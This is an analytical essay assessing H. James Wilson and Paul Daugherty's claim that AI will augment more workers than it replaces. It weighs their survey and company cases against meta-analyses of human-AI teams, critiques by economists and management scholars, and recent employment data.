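# Criticisms of H. James Wilson's claim that AI will augment workers more than replace them

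## What Wilson and Daugherty claim

H. James Wilson is a researcher at Accenture, a consulting and technology services firm. Since 2018, he and Paul R. Daugherty, a longtime colleague there, have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will change work mainly by making people more capable, and that companies that pair people with machines will do better than those that use machines to replace them. They made the case that year in a *Harvard Business Review* article and a book for managers.

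Wilson and Daugherty open their article *Collaborative Intelligence* by acknowledging that AI is getting good at jobs such as diagnosing disease and translating languages, and that the fear it will replace workers throughout the economy is reasonable. They do not expect that fear to come true, and think the technology's larger impact will be in "complementing and augmenting human capabilities, not replacing ..."

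Accenture's page on *Human + Machine* lists Wilson as the firm's global managing director for thought leadership and technology research. Daugherty was its chief technology and innovation officer when the book came out. He retired in 2024 after 38 years at Accenture and is now AI advisory chair at the private equity firm TPG, according to *Paul Daugherty*, a profile from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Accenture earns money from the kind of redesign that the two recommend, which is a reason to examine their evidence closely but does not make them wrong. They give the book's royalties to education and retraining programs.

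### Automation, augmentation and replacement

Much of the disagreement over Wilson and Daugherty's central sentence comes from its vocabulary. Automation means that a machine takes over a task with little or no further human involvement. Augmentation means that a person and a machine work closely together on a task. Replacement means that a company no longer needs a worker, or a whole job, because machines do the work. Automation and augmentation describe changes to tasks, so a company can automate a task without replacing the worker who did it.

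In *Human + Machine*, Daugherty and Wilson (2018) describe software that collects the data on an insurance claim and makes a preliminary analysis, so that the claims processor can settle complex cases and deal with unhappy customers. The software automates the data collection, and the processor still has a job. But suppose each processor can now close twice as many claims and the number of claims stays the same. The insurer then needs half as many processors, and some lose their jobs, even though the software augments those who stay. Daugherty and Wilson could therefore be right that AI mostly augments the people who work with it and still be wrong about how many people that will be.

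Wilson and Daugherty's use of "augment" adds to the difficulty. They define AI as systems that "extend human capability by sensing, comprehending, acting, and learning," which makes augmentation part of the definition before any evidence is considered. They also don't always use "augment" for the winning strategy. In the book, firms fall behind when they use AI "merely to automate in a traditional fashion." Daugherty and Wilson's *Start Imagining a Future of Human + Machine*, a short manifesto from April 2018, instead describes the laggards as firms that use AI "merely to augment their existing processes." The two versions agree only that leaving an old process as it was is a mistake. But a company could rebuild a process from scratch around machines alone, so rebuilding it doesn't require keeping people in it.

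### The missing middle

Daugherty and Wilson place work on a spectrum. Leading, empathizing, creating and judging belong to people at one end, while activities such as carrying out transactions, repeating steps and making predictions belong to machines at the other. The "missing middle" is their name for the work in between, in which people and machines help each other. They call it missing because almost no one talks about it and few companies have tried to fill it.

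Their fullest example is Stitch Fix, an online clothing company that picks out clothes for its customers and lets them return whatever they do not like. Algorithms use structured information, such as measurements, style surveys and brand preferences, to narrow the stock to a manageable number of options, which saves the company's human stylists a long search. A stylist (there were more than 2,800 when the book appeared) then considers less structured material, such as a customer's Pinterest board or a message about why they want new clothes, and makes the final selection. The software also varies what it displays to discourage stylists from repeating the same recommendations. The stylists' selections help improve the algorithm in turn, because each customer's decision to keep or return an item becomes training data. The stylists learn from these decisions too.

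Wilson and Daugherty draw six roles from cases like this, three in which people help machines and three in which machines help people. People *train* machines, for instance by correcting a chatbot's replies until it answers a frustrated customer with some sympathy. They *explain* what machines do, as when an analyst works out why an algorithm made a harmful mistake. They also *sustain* machines by keeping them effective and ethical over time. Machines *amplify* what people can do with data. For example, a designer at the software company Autodesk enters the weight and propulsion limits for a drone, receives many unfamiliar designs, and picks one to refine. Machines also *interact* with people at scale, through assistants such as Microsoft's Cortana. Finally, they *embody*, which is Wilson and Daugherty's term for extending a worker's physical reach. At a BMW plant in Dingolfing, Germany,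 a worker prepares a gear casing while a lightweight robot arm beside her lifts a twelve-pound gear and sets it inside.

Some of these roles are new occupations, and others are new ways of doing old ones. A company may need only a few people to train and explain a system that thousands of others use, so the number of roles listed is a poor guide to the number of jobs.

### Four premises

The authors do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it breaks down into four premises:

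1. People and machines have complementary strengths, and the difference between them will last.
2. Companies that pair people with machines outperform the rest, while gains from automation alone "will eventually stall."
3. Most workers will therefore keep their jobs or move into better ones, provided that they get retraining.
4. Managers should redesign work around the pairing of people and machines.

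Daugherty and Wilson's premise is that people and machines have complementary strengths. They credit people with creativity, improvisation, dexterity, judgment and social skill, and machines with speed, accuracy, repetition, prediction and scale. They write that folding a towel is easy for a person but very hard for a machine, while the reverse is true of finding a hidden pattern in a huge dataset. People can cope with scarce data, while machines do best when data are plentiful. These observations describe the technology of 2018, and the premise holds only if they, or others like them, stay true. Daugherty and Wilson do expect tasks to continue shifting to robots. In their Stitch Fix example, the algorithm gets slightly better at choosing clothes with each returned shirt.

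Two further arguments could support the premise even if machines improved a great deal. The first is about accountability. Some AI systems reach decisions that no one can explain, so Wilson and Daugherty hold that medicine and law will generally require a person in the process. This argument does not depend on the person being better at the task. The second is comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do what it is relatively best at, even if one party is better at everything. In an April 2025 interview that Marr (2025) published as *Human Plus AI*, Wilson advised leaders to divide tasks between people and machines on this basis. The principle could leave work for people even if machines become very capable, though it does not by itself guarantee good wages.

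Daugherty and Wilson place their premise about company performance in a history of three waves of change in business. In the first, Henry Ford's assembly line standardized work. In the second, from the 1970s to the 1990s, computers automated it. In the present wave, processes adapt continuously to live data. They argue that gains from the older kind of automation have been leveling off because companies have already achieved most of the savings available from fixed sequences of steps. They compare automating an old process to the first satellite navigation devices, which put a paper map on a screen, and the new approach to Waze, the app that reroutes drivers around traffic as it builds up. The comparison is a good argument for rebuilding a process around live data, but a weaker one for keeping a worker in it.

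Wilson and Daugherty also apply this premise at two levels, the human-machine pair and the firm. In the manifesto, they write that people and machines together achieve "far better outcomes than either could achieve alone." They also claim that companies that build such pairs become the leaders of their industries, relying on a survey and case studies covering about 1,500 organizations. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the other, since a pair could outperform both the person and the machine and still cost more than the machine working alone.

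Wilson and Daugherty write that automation in the second wave "decimated the ranks" of factory workers, bookkeepers, bank tellers and travel agents. In the third wave, they claim, companies need people "more than ever," to build and train AI systems as well as to work with them. They accept that AI will bring dislocation to many, and they make retraining a condition of the good outcome. But better company performance does not necessarily preserve jobs, because a company can outperform its rivals with fewer employees, as the insurance example suggests. To preserve jobs, demand must grow along with output, or new tasks must appear about as fast as machines take over the old ones.

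The last premise is advice to managers. In *Why People + Machines Is The Winning Formula For The Digital Age*, an article in Chief Executive, Daugherty and Wilson criticize the usual habit of listing what people do and what machines do, then moving tasks from one list to the other. They want managers to rethink the whole process. The book organizes this advice under five headings with the acronym MELDS: mindset, experimentation, leadership, data and skills. The skills heading covers eight "fusion skills," such as knowing how to question an AI system well and when to trust its output. They also advise companies to automate routine work first and then turn to collaboration, and they describe the leading firms in their survey as having already "maximized automation."

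### The forecast and the advice

The case therefore contains a forecast about what AI will do to companies and jobs, and advice about what managers should do with it. One can be wrong even if the other is right. If most companies automate and cut staff, the forecast about jobs is wrong, but the advice might still be sound for any company that follows it. Workers might also keep their jobs because companies are slow to adopt AI, or because demand for what they make is growing. The forecast would then look correct, but this would not support the advice.

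Mark T. Peters, a retired US Air Force officer who reviewed *Human + Machine* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, objects only to the book's advice. He strongly recommends the book to strategic leaders but finds many of its proposals simplistic: "buy the machine, train the algorithm, and watch the cash mount up." Peters points out that fitting an AI system to a particular business takes a great deal of technical skill, which is a fair warning to managers but has no bearing on whether AI will replace workers.

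Competition links Wilson and Daugherty's forecast to their advice. They predict that augmentation will be AI's larger effect, yet by their own count fewer than one company in ten was working the way they recommend in 2018. For the forecast to hold, those few must pull ahead and the rest must either copy them or fail. They say as much in the book's conclusion, where they predict a vast difference between winners and losers "within the next decade" that will depend on how companies use AI, not just on whether they have it. That gives the forecast a rough deadline of 2028.

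### What the authors kept and changed after 2018

Daugherty and Wilson's second book together, *Radically Human* (2022), keeps the thesis and widens the subject to business strategy. It introduces the acronym IDEAS, for intelligence, data, expertise, architecture and strategy, and favors AI that learns from less data, closer to the way people learn. The chapter on expertise repeats the six roles of the missing middle, then moves from machine learning to "machine teaching," with more weight on the knowledge human experts pass on to machines.

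In 2024 Wilson and Daugherty published an expanded edition of *Human + Machine* that covers generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. It keeps the six roles, the five principles and the eight fusion skills. In the introduction, *What's Our Role in the Age of AI?*, they recall that most observers in 2018 expected automation to wipe out millions of jobs, and they note that "jobs didn't disappear." This is evidence against the most alarming predictions of that time, but it is weaker evidence for their own, because employment would also have held up if companies had barely begun to use AI.

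Their articles from these years extend the argument to generative AI. Wilson and Daugherty (2024), in *Embracing Gen AI at Work*, estimate that the technology can augment, automate or reinvent more than 40 percent of all work activity in the United States. The figure combines all three, so it doesn't show whether AI will augment more work than it automates. A few months later, Wilson and Daugherty (2025), in *The Secret to Successful AI-Driven Process Redesign*, state more definitely that generative AI is putting workers at the center of machine-assisted processes "rather than displacing" them. They add that employees with no technical training can now direct AI in ordinary language, so employees as well as their managers can start changes to a process.

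Wilson most recently restated his position in full in the interview with Marr. "Data" in the five principles has become "digital core," which includes cloud computing, and he claims as strongly as before that humans and AI together outperform either alone. He cites a Lithuanian researcher who adapted AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to a problem about how proteins interact. Wilson said that earlier methods reached about 74 percent accuracy after weeks of manual effort, that AlphaFold alone would have scored essentially zero, and that the combination reached 88 percent in a few hours. The gain over the older methods is large, but the zero is weaker evidence because AlphaFold was not designed for that problem.

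Since Daugherty retired, Wilson has continued to write with other co-authors. In *Design Processes to Evolve with Emerging Technology*, Sharma, Guan and Wilson (2026) discuss agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They present Waymo, whose taxis run without drivers, as one of the industry leaders. In 2018, Daugherty and Wilson mentioned the prediction that self-driving vehicles would one day replace taxi, delivery and truck drivers, and conceded that it might prove true "for certain jobs."

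## Whether pairing people with AI performs better

Wilson and Daugherty use a survey and company cases to support their premise that pairing people with AI improves performance. Other researchers have since run experiments that compare how well a person and an AI system do a task together with how well each does it alone. The two bodies of evidence seem to conflict, partly because they compare the pair with different things.

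### The company survey

The survey appears as one chart with a short caption in the 2018 article, included in Harvard Business Review's *HBR’s 10 Must Reads on AI, Analytics, and the New Machine Age*. Wilson and Daugherty counted how many of their five principles for managers (the book's MELDS, slightly reworded) each of 1,075 companies in 12 industries had adopted. According to the caption, the more principles a company had adopted, the better its AI projects did on "speed, cost savings, revenues, or other operational measures." The chart's scale runs up to a sevenfold improvement. Companies that had adopted none of the principles used only "basic, noncollaborative AI."

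Wilson has described the result in stronger terms. In an interview for Salesforce's *Humans Are Underrated*, he said that companies that rebuild work around collaboration outperform automation-only companies by more than three times, and often more than six. In their Chief Executive article, he and Daugherty add that 71 percent of the most collaborative companies saw a tenfold improvement in at least one process.

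These effects are very large, and the article gives readers little way to check them. It includes no questionnaire, response rate or data, and it doesn't explain how a single scale can combine a faster process with higher revenue. The book's descriptions of the sample also vary. One chapter refers to more than 1,500 "practitioners" and another to more than 1,500 companies "now using or testing AI." The conclusion mentions observation and case analysis at 450 organizations within a sample of 1,500. These descriptions could be consistent, for instance if one practitioner answered for each company, but Daugherty and Wilson don't say so.

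Surveys like this one generally rely on managers to judge their own projects, and a manager who has spent two years rebuilding a claims department has good reason to remember the effort as a success. The survey also has a selection problem if its sample contains only companies that are using or testing AI, because it leaves out those that tried it and gave up. The tenfold figure has a separate selection problem, because a company with forty processes can report on just its best one.

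Confounding is harder to deal with, and it would remain even if every manager answered accurately. It occurs when a third factor, such as good management, leads companies both to adopt the advice and to do well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 well-run companies adopt the five principles, as do 20 of 100 badly run ones. Suppose also that the principles have no effect, so 70 percent of the well-run companies and 30 percent of the badly run ones improve whether or not they adopt them. Then 62 of the 100 adopters improve (56 well-run and 6 badly run), compared with 38 of the 100 others (14 well-run and 24 badly run). A survey would show a gap of 24 percentage points even though the principles had no effect. Confounding could also produce the steady rise in Wilson and Daugherty's chart, if better-run companies tend to adopt more of the principles.

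Of the five principles, only the one about redesigning work and building skills clearly concerns people working with AI. A company that wanted to run a warehouse without any people would still benefit from a clear strategy, careful experiments and good data. The survey could therefore show that well-managed AI projects beat badly managed ones, yet provide little evidence about whether a person belongs in the process. A single survey also cannot show that the gains from automation "eventually stall," since that would require following the same companies for years.

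Another article in the Harvard Business Review collection partly supports Wilson and Daugherty. Thomas Davenport and Rajeev Ronanki studied 152 AI projects and surveyed 250 executives, using data credited to Deloitte, a rival of Accenture. They too advise companies to augment people rather than replace them, and they found that automating office work seldom led to staff cuts. But they also found that highly ambitious projects were less likely to succeed than modest improvements to existing processes. Davenport and Ronanki therefore recommend an "incremental rather than a transformative approach," which is nearly the reverse of what Wilson and Daugherty recommend.

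### Accenture's interest in the answer

A harsher criticism is that the research is a form of marketing. Forrester's *Your AI Reinvention Needs An Engine* describes Accenture's "reinvention services," which redesign a client's work, its workforce and the tools its employees use, much as the book advises. Accenture also owns the book's copyright, and one of the book's notes cites Accenture's client work as a source for an estimate. If companies could get most of the benefit of AI by installing software, they would have less need for a consulting firm to redesign their work.

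In Accenture's defense, consultants see inside many more companies than most academics do, and may learn true things there that are hard to find elsewhere. Accenture also has a financial interest in automation, since a consulting firm can charge for automating a department. Outside funding doesn't always lead to findings the funder would welcome, either, as Michelle Vaccaro, the lead author of the experimental research most awkward for Wilson's claim, held a fellowship funded by Accenture.

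Reviewers have mostly not questioned the survey. Meyer, in *Don't Fear the Robots*, says Daugherty and Wilson argue "persuasively," but calls the book "fanciful" and doubts some of the jobs it predicts, such as human resources specialists for robots. *Mind Over Matter*, Tatu's favorable review of *Radically Human*, describes the two as "veteran IT consultants" and reports that this second book draws on surveys of 8,300 and 4,000 companies. Larger samples reduce the role of chance, but they do not remove confounding or make managers better judges of their own projects.

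### The company cases

Wilson and Daugherty's cases are more concrete than the survey, but the two chose them to illustrate their argument. The article's table lists examples from fifteen organizations and presents every one as an improvement. Some of these examples involve little collaboration between people and AI. At the bank Morgan Stanley, for instance, automated advisers offer clients a range of investments.

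Unilever, the consumer goods company, uses AI to screen job applicants. Applicants play online games and then record a video interview, and AI assesses both. Recruiters meet only the candidates whom the AI ranks highest, and they make the final decision. Applications doubled to 30,000 within a year, the average time to a decision fell from four months to four weeks, and recruiters spent 75 percent less time reviewing applications. Much of this gain in speed and scale came from automating the first rounds, and Wilson and Daugherty admit that it was too early to tell whether Unilever was hiring better employees.

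Stitch Fix, where stylists choose from an algorithm's shortlist, is the book's "prime example" of the missing middle. In 2021, The Verge, citing BuzzFeed, reported that about 1,500 stylists, roughly a third of the total, had left after the company announced new scheduling rules. Some of them said the algorithm was choosing every item in a growing number of orders, while the stylist only wrote a note or dealt with complaints. "We knew from the beginning we were teaching the algorithm," one said. Stitch Fix replied that its stylists were "instrumental" to the service. At the time, the company's quarterly revenue was up 44 percent in a year, and it had 4.1 million active clients.

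Stitch Fix's performance later declined. Fortune (2023) reported that quarterly revenue had fallen 22 percent from a year earlier, and that the company was cutting about a fifth of its salaried employees and replacing its chief executive. Stitch Fix later ended full-time employment for stylists. Retail Dive and Retail TouchPoints' *Why Stitch Fix is Focusing on its Human Stylists* both describe how it then began to promote them again. By July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the company had cut $500 million in costs and reported five straight quarters of revenue growth. It had 2.39 million active clients, about 40 percent fewer than in 2021.

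A supporter of Wilson could say that Stitch Fix suffered when it relied too much on its algorithm and recovered when it returned to its stylists. A critic could answer that sales grew fast while the company was increasing its reliance on the algorithm, and that the recovery followed deep cuts, including to stylists' jobs. Both explanations are harder to confirm because the pandemic had brought many shoppers online. The case shows that a company can pair people with AI from the start and still lose a large share of its customers.

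### What the experiments found

An experiment can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the same task to people, to an AI system and to the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in a meta-analysis titled *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They question the common assumption, shared by Wilson and Daugherty, that a person and an AI system together should beat either one alone.

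They compared the human-AI pair with the person working alone, and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Beating the person counts as a gain over the human alone, but the pair achieves synergy only if it also beats the AI.

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error rates and quality scores, so Vaccaro and her colleagues converted their 370 results to a common unit called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples:

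*g* = (average for the pair − average for the comparison) ÷ standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9))

Here *N* is the total number of participants in two separate groups, and the last term is close to 1 unless *N* is small. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a lead of about 5 points.

The pairs did better than people working alone by 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). On the same imaginary test, the average pair would score about 6 points above the person and 2 points below the better of the two. AI helped people, but on average, using the stronger partner alone would have worked better still.

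Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this happens. Both had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Pair against the person alone | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

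With the hotel reviews, people could have scored 73 percent by accepting every AI answer, but they scored four points lower because they overruled the AI too often when it was right. With the birds, people were good enough at the task to notice many of the AI's mistakes, and the AI helped them with some of their own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

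A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right about 88 percent of the time on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds. Real mistakes often overlap, so these figures are probably too high. Still, they suggest that the person and the AI could have complemented each other on both tasks, and that the pair failed on the reviews by choosing badly between their answers.

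The same pattern holds across the whole collection. Pairs beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The second result matters more as AI overtakes people at more tasks. Pairs also did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and did better when creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The 0.19 figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

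The results varied widely, almost entirely because of real differences between the experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The gain over the human alone may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers found signs that journals favor studies in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for synergy.

### The 2026 update

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents that search for studies, select those that qualify, extract the numbers and update the results. By October 26, 2026, the agents had screened 15,495 records and kept 420 peer-reviewed papers containing 1,955 results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an AI model from another company check further samples. That model's decisions matched 90 percent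 of the agents' decisions about titles and abstracts and 83 percent of those about full papers, and its check of the extracted data found no incorrect figures.

The results resemble those of 2024. Pairs of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. That shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the studies are different and the margins of error overlap, so it is not good evidence of a decline. Without the most unusual experiments, the shortfall is 0.20.

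Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so most research on generative AI at work cannot show synergy, however well people do with the technology. The same limit applies to some of the best evidence from real companies. Fortune (2025) describes a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which working with AI was as good as working with another person. That is an impressive result for augmentation, but it does not include a comparison with AI working alone.

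The update also offers some support for Wilson's claim. Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by each handling different parts of a task. The researchers consider this a hypothesis to test in future experiments, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

### Whether better design would change the result

Defenders of collaboration can reply that the experiments tested a poor version of it. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI offered an answer and a person made the final decision. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average effect in those three was positive, at 0.22, but with so few results the true figure could easily be zero or below. The experiments therefore barely tested Wilson and Daugherty's advice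 that companies divide work according to the strengths of people and AI.

Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, agrees that it would be wrong to give up on collaboration. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, he calls the negative result "our most surprising finding" and says companies need to redesign the whole process by which people and AI work together. Wilson and Daugherty give similar advice, but Malone is describing what better-designed pairs might achieve, while they claim that leading companies have already achieved it.

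In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika (2025) offer a fuller explanation of why pairs fail, though they do not discuss Wilson or Daugherty. They distinguish automation tools, such as automatic transmissions, which are supposed to work without a person's expertise, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which make that expertise more effective. They argue that an automation tool that can't quite do the whole job also makes a bad collaboration tool, because it gets in the expert's way.

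Autor and Manyika's main example is CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays. MIT researchers found that it outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists in their experiment, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists often overrode its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design. CheXpert was built to read a scan as a radiologist would, but it had no access to the medical histories and conversations that radiologists also use. Radiologists also couldn't discuss a disagreement with it, so they had to choose between its estimate and their own.

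As an example of a better outcome, they cite a study of 2,133 difficult medical cases. By their account, doctors combined with AI were right on about 85 percent more cases than doctors alone, and on 15 to 20 percent more than AI alone. The pairing produced synergy because the doctors and the AI tended to miss different things, so each could make up for the other's errors.

Autor and Manyika's argument explains many of the failures, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Wilson's. They write that "collaboration is not intrinsically better than automation," and that it would be ridiculous to collaborate with an elevator. They consider collaboration better where a machine can't yet do the whole job and human expertise is still needed. Wilson and Daugherty present it as the winning strategy for companies in general.

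### Which comparison Wilson's claim needs

Wilson and Daugherty's own standard, in both their Harvard Business Review article and their manifesto, is that a person and an AI should do better together than either could alone. On average, the experiments have not found this effect, which is called synergy. Wilson and Daugherty's cases rarely test for it. For example, they report that Danske Bank improved its fraud detection by 50 percent with AI, but that compares a new system with an old one. The case that comes closest to a test is BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Wilson told Salesforce that teams of people and robots there were about 85 percent more productive. The interviewer's text adds that this is in comparison with either people or robots alone, but doesn't explain how anyone measured it.

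In some situations, pairing a person with AI only needs to beat the person working alone. The law may require a doctor to sign off on a diagnosis, or a person may catch rare errors that would do great damage. AI also cannot do some tasks at all without a person, and the 2024 meta-analysis excluded these because they have no AI-only score to compare against. In all these situations the evidence supports Wilson, since people usually do better with AI than without it. But it supports keeping people because of the law, the risk of errors or the AI's limits, which is a weaker claim than that pairs perform best.

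None of these experiments measures whether companies that pair people with AI outperform their competitors. Wilson and Daugherty's only evidence for that is their survey and their cases. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organizations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommended randomized tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together. A company that ran such a test on its own work, and measured wages as well as accuracy, would learn more about Wilson's claim than from the 2018 chart.

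## Whether augmentation protects workers from replacement

Wilson and Daugherty expect most workers to keep their jobs or move into better ones if they get retraining. This doesn't follow from the claim that people and AI work well together. An employee who works well with AI is safe from replacement only while the company still needs a person for the work, and critics give several reasons why that need may shrink.

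### From augmentation to automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Management*, by the management scholars Raisch and Krakowski (2021), is the fullest critique that names Wilson and Daugherty. It reviews their book, *Human + Machine*, alongside two other business books that favor augmentation, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee and by Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby. All three books treat automation and augmentation as alternatives, so a company automates a routine task and augments a complex one. Raisch and Krakowski find this hard to refute for one task at one moment, but they object that it leaves out what happens to that task over several years and to the tasks around it.

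A company usually can't automate a complex task at first, because no one can write down the rules for doing it. It therefore asks its experts to work on the task with a machine, supplying examples, rejecting false patterns and correcting the machine's model over many rounds. If the model becomes reliable enough, the company has the rules it lacked and can take the experts out of the task.

Raisch and Krakowski's main example is Symrise, a large fragrance company. Its AI system searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between combinations of ingredients and types of customer. The company's master perfumers confirmed, rejected or refined these links and added others. After two years, Symrise considered the model good enough to generate ideas for new fragrances by itself, which it does faster and more widely than the perfumers could.

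By automating that task, Symrise also augmented the ones before and after it. Perfumers now begin by entering a customer's wishes and limits into the system, and they often revise these once they see the results. Later they use their sense of smell and experience to choose one of the proposed formulas, then try out different doses of each ingredient with the system, sometimes over hundreds of rounds.

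The perfumers thus taught a machine to do part of their job and still had work afterward. Raisch and Krakowski don't say whether Symrise needed as many perfumers as before, and they rely on a published account of the company rather than their own research there. The case shows that augmentation can lead to automation, but not how often this happens or how many jobs are lost as a result. Stitch Fix's stylists likewise train the algorithm they work with.

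Automated work can also come to need people again. JPMorgan Chase's human resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to find good predictors of job performance, and the bank then automated the assessment of candidates. Raisch and Krakowski point out that if bankers come to need data science skills, which the old employee records don't cover, the bank will have to bring its experts back to rebuild the model. They expect this cycle to continue because they see limits to what machines can do. The cycle would give people recurring work, though not necessarily the same people or as many of them.

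Raisch and Krakowski also argue that a company can harm itself by focusing only on augmentation. Augmentation takes a lot of expert time, often fails, and is hard to copy from one setting to another. It also leaves human biases in place, and managers who have invested heavily in a failing project may respond by investing more. A company that only automates has different problems, including price competition with rivals that do the same and the loss of the skills it would need to change course. Raisch and Krakowski therefore recommend combining the two. For example, the investment bank UBS automated the handling of clients' transfer requests, which had taken a banker 45 minutes each, and its bankers used the time saved to develop trading strategies with a second AI tool.

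They give no example of a company that suffered from too much augmentation, so this part of their case is mostly theory. They also overstate how well it applies to Wilson and Daugherty, whose *Human + Machine* tells companies to automate routine work first. Their argument about time is more damaging. If augmentation is sometimes a step toward automation, workers whose jobs AI augments today can't conclude that those jobs are safe.

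### Whether demand for workers keeps up

The economist Daniel Susskind, author of *A World Without Work*, raises a broader objection that isn't aimed at Wilson and Daugherty. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he said that technology substitutes for workers at some tasks and complements them by raising demand for their work at others. Susskind accepts that people have feared automation for centuries and have been wrong, because the complementing force has so far been stronger. But he sees good reasons to worry that this could change during the 21st century.

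An insurer whose processors can each close twice as many claims as before still needs all of them if the number of claims also doubles, perhaps because cheaper insurance attracts more customers. Growth of this kind has often protected jobs, but it doesn't if software can settle the additional claims, because the insurer can then double in size without needing more processors.

Susskind thinks this is increasingly likely because economists misjudged which tasks machines could do. They assumed a machine could do a task only if a person could explain its rules to a programmer, which seemed to protect work such as driving or diagnosing disease. Machines then learned to do these tasks in other ways. A system built at Stanford, for instance, judges whether a freckle is cancerous by comparing it with 129,450 earlier cases. When accountants told Susskind that their clients came to them for the personal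 touch, he replied that they mainly wanted their taxes done well.

He makes an exception for work in which people value the human effort itself. Diners at expensive restaurants have felt cheated when they learned that their coffee came from a capsule machine, although people struggle to taste the difference in blind tests. He thinks teaching and nursing may be protected in the same way. He also expects demand for human work to decline gradually rather than collapse, with inequality growing as it does. His argument is a good reason not to rely on history alone, but it doesn't show that the balance has already shifted.

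### What employers gain from replacing workers

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) doesn't mention Wilson and Daugherty, but he agrees with much of their advice. He argues that AI designed to augment people can create far more value than AI designed to imitate them. Augmentation also leaves workers with bargaining power, since a company that needs them has to share some of the gains. However, he thinks engineers, executives and policymakers all have too strong an incentive to automate.

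Engineers have aimed to match human performance since Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. Executives often find it simpler to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign a whole process, and they can predict the saving more easily than the revenue from a new product. US tax policy encourages replacement by taxing labor income more heavily than capital income. Brynjolfsson also expects companies to invest too little in retraining, because they pay for it while much of the benefit goes to others.

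Wilson and Daugherty can answer that if companies that augment their workers outperform their competitors, owners will choose augmentation out of self-interest. But the main evidence that these companies do better is Wilson and Daugherty's own company survey, which cannot separate the effect of collaboration from that of good management. Brynjolfsson's argument would also hold if augmentation were better in the long run, so long as automation pays sooner or more reliably. In that case, Wilson and Daugherty could be giving good advice that most companies have reason to ignore, and their forecast would be wrong.

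### Who does the unseen work

Other critics object to the word "collaboration." Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, addresses researchers who study how people use computers and doesn't name Wilson or Daugherty. He accepts that the phrase is well meant, as an alternative to stories about machines taking every job, but argues that it credits machines with work done by people their users never see, above all the workers who label the data AI systems learn from.

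Many of these workers live in poorer countries. Sarkar cites a Time magazine investigation that found Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour helping to build ChatGPT's filters for toxic content, and that many suffered lasting psychological harm. At one Indian labeling company, the starting wage was about $200 a month. Employers in India often require a university degree for this work and present it as the start of a career in AI, but labelers who tried to move into engineering learned that they lacked the right skills and experience.

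Data labelers are trainers in Wilson and Daugherty's sense, since they help machines learn. Much of this work would not exist without AI, so it supports Wilson and Daugherty on the number of jobs, but it is poor evidence that those jobs are better.

Sarkar also describes a 2022 study by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, who interviewed AI developers about the experts who label their data. The experts included radiologists, farmers, teachers and wildlife patrollers, and some were labeling data for systems meant to automate part of their own work. The developers called them "lazy" and "non-compliant," and tried to improve their output with surveillance, incentives and penalties instead of discussing the task with them. This left the experts less room to use their judgment, which Sarkar describes as deskilling, but the study didn't measure whether they lost any skill.

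Symrise's perfumers and Stitch Fix's stylists contributed knowledge to models that their employers own, and the employers decide whether the next versions still need them.

### The employment record

Wilson and Daugherty wrote in 2024 that jobs had not disappeared, and for employment as a whole this is still true. The most detailed evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

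Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The researchers attribute the gap to a drop in hiring. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI have not become more likely to leave or lose them, but companies are hiring fewer young workers for those jobs. People usually picture replacement as a company installing a machine and dismissing someone, which leaves out this decline in hiring.

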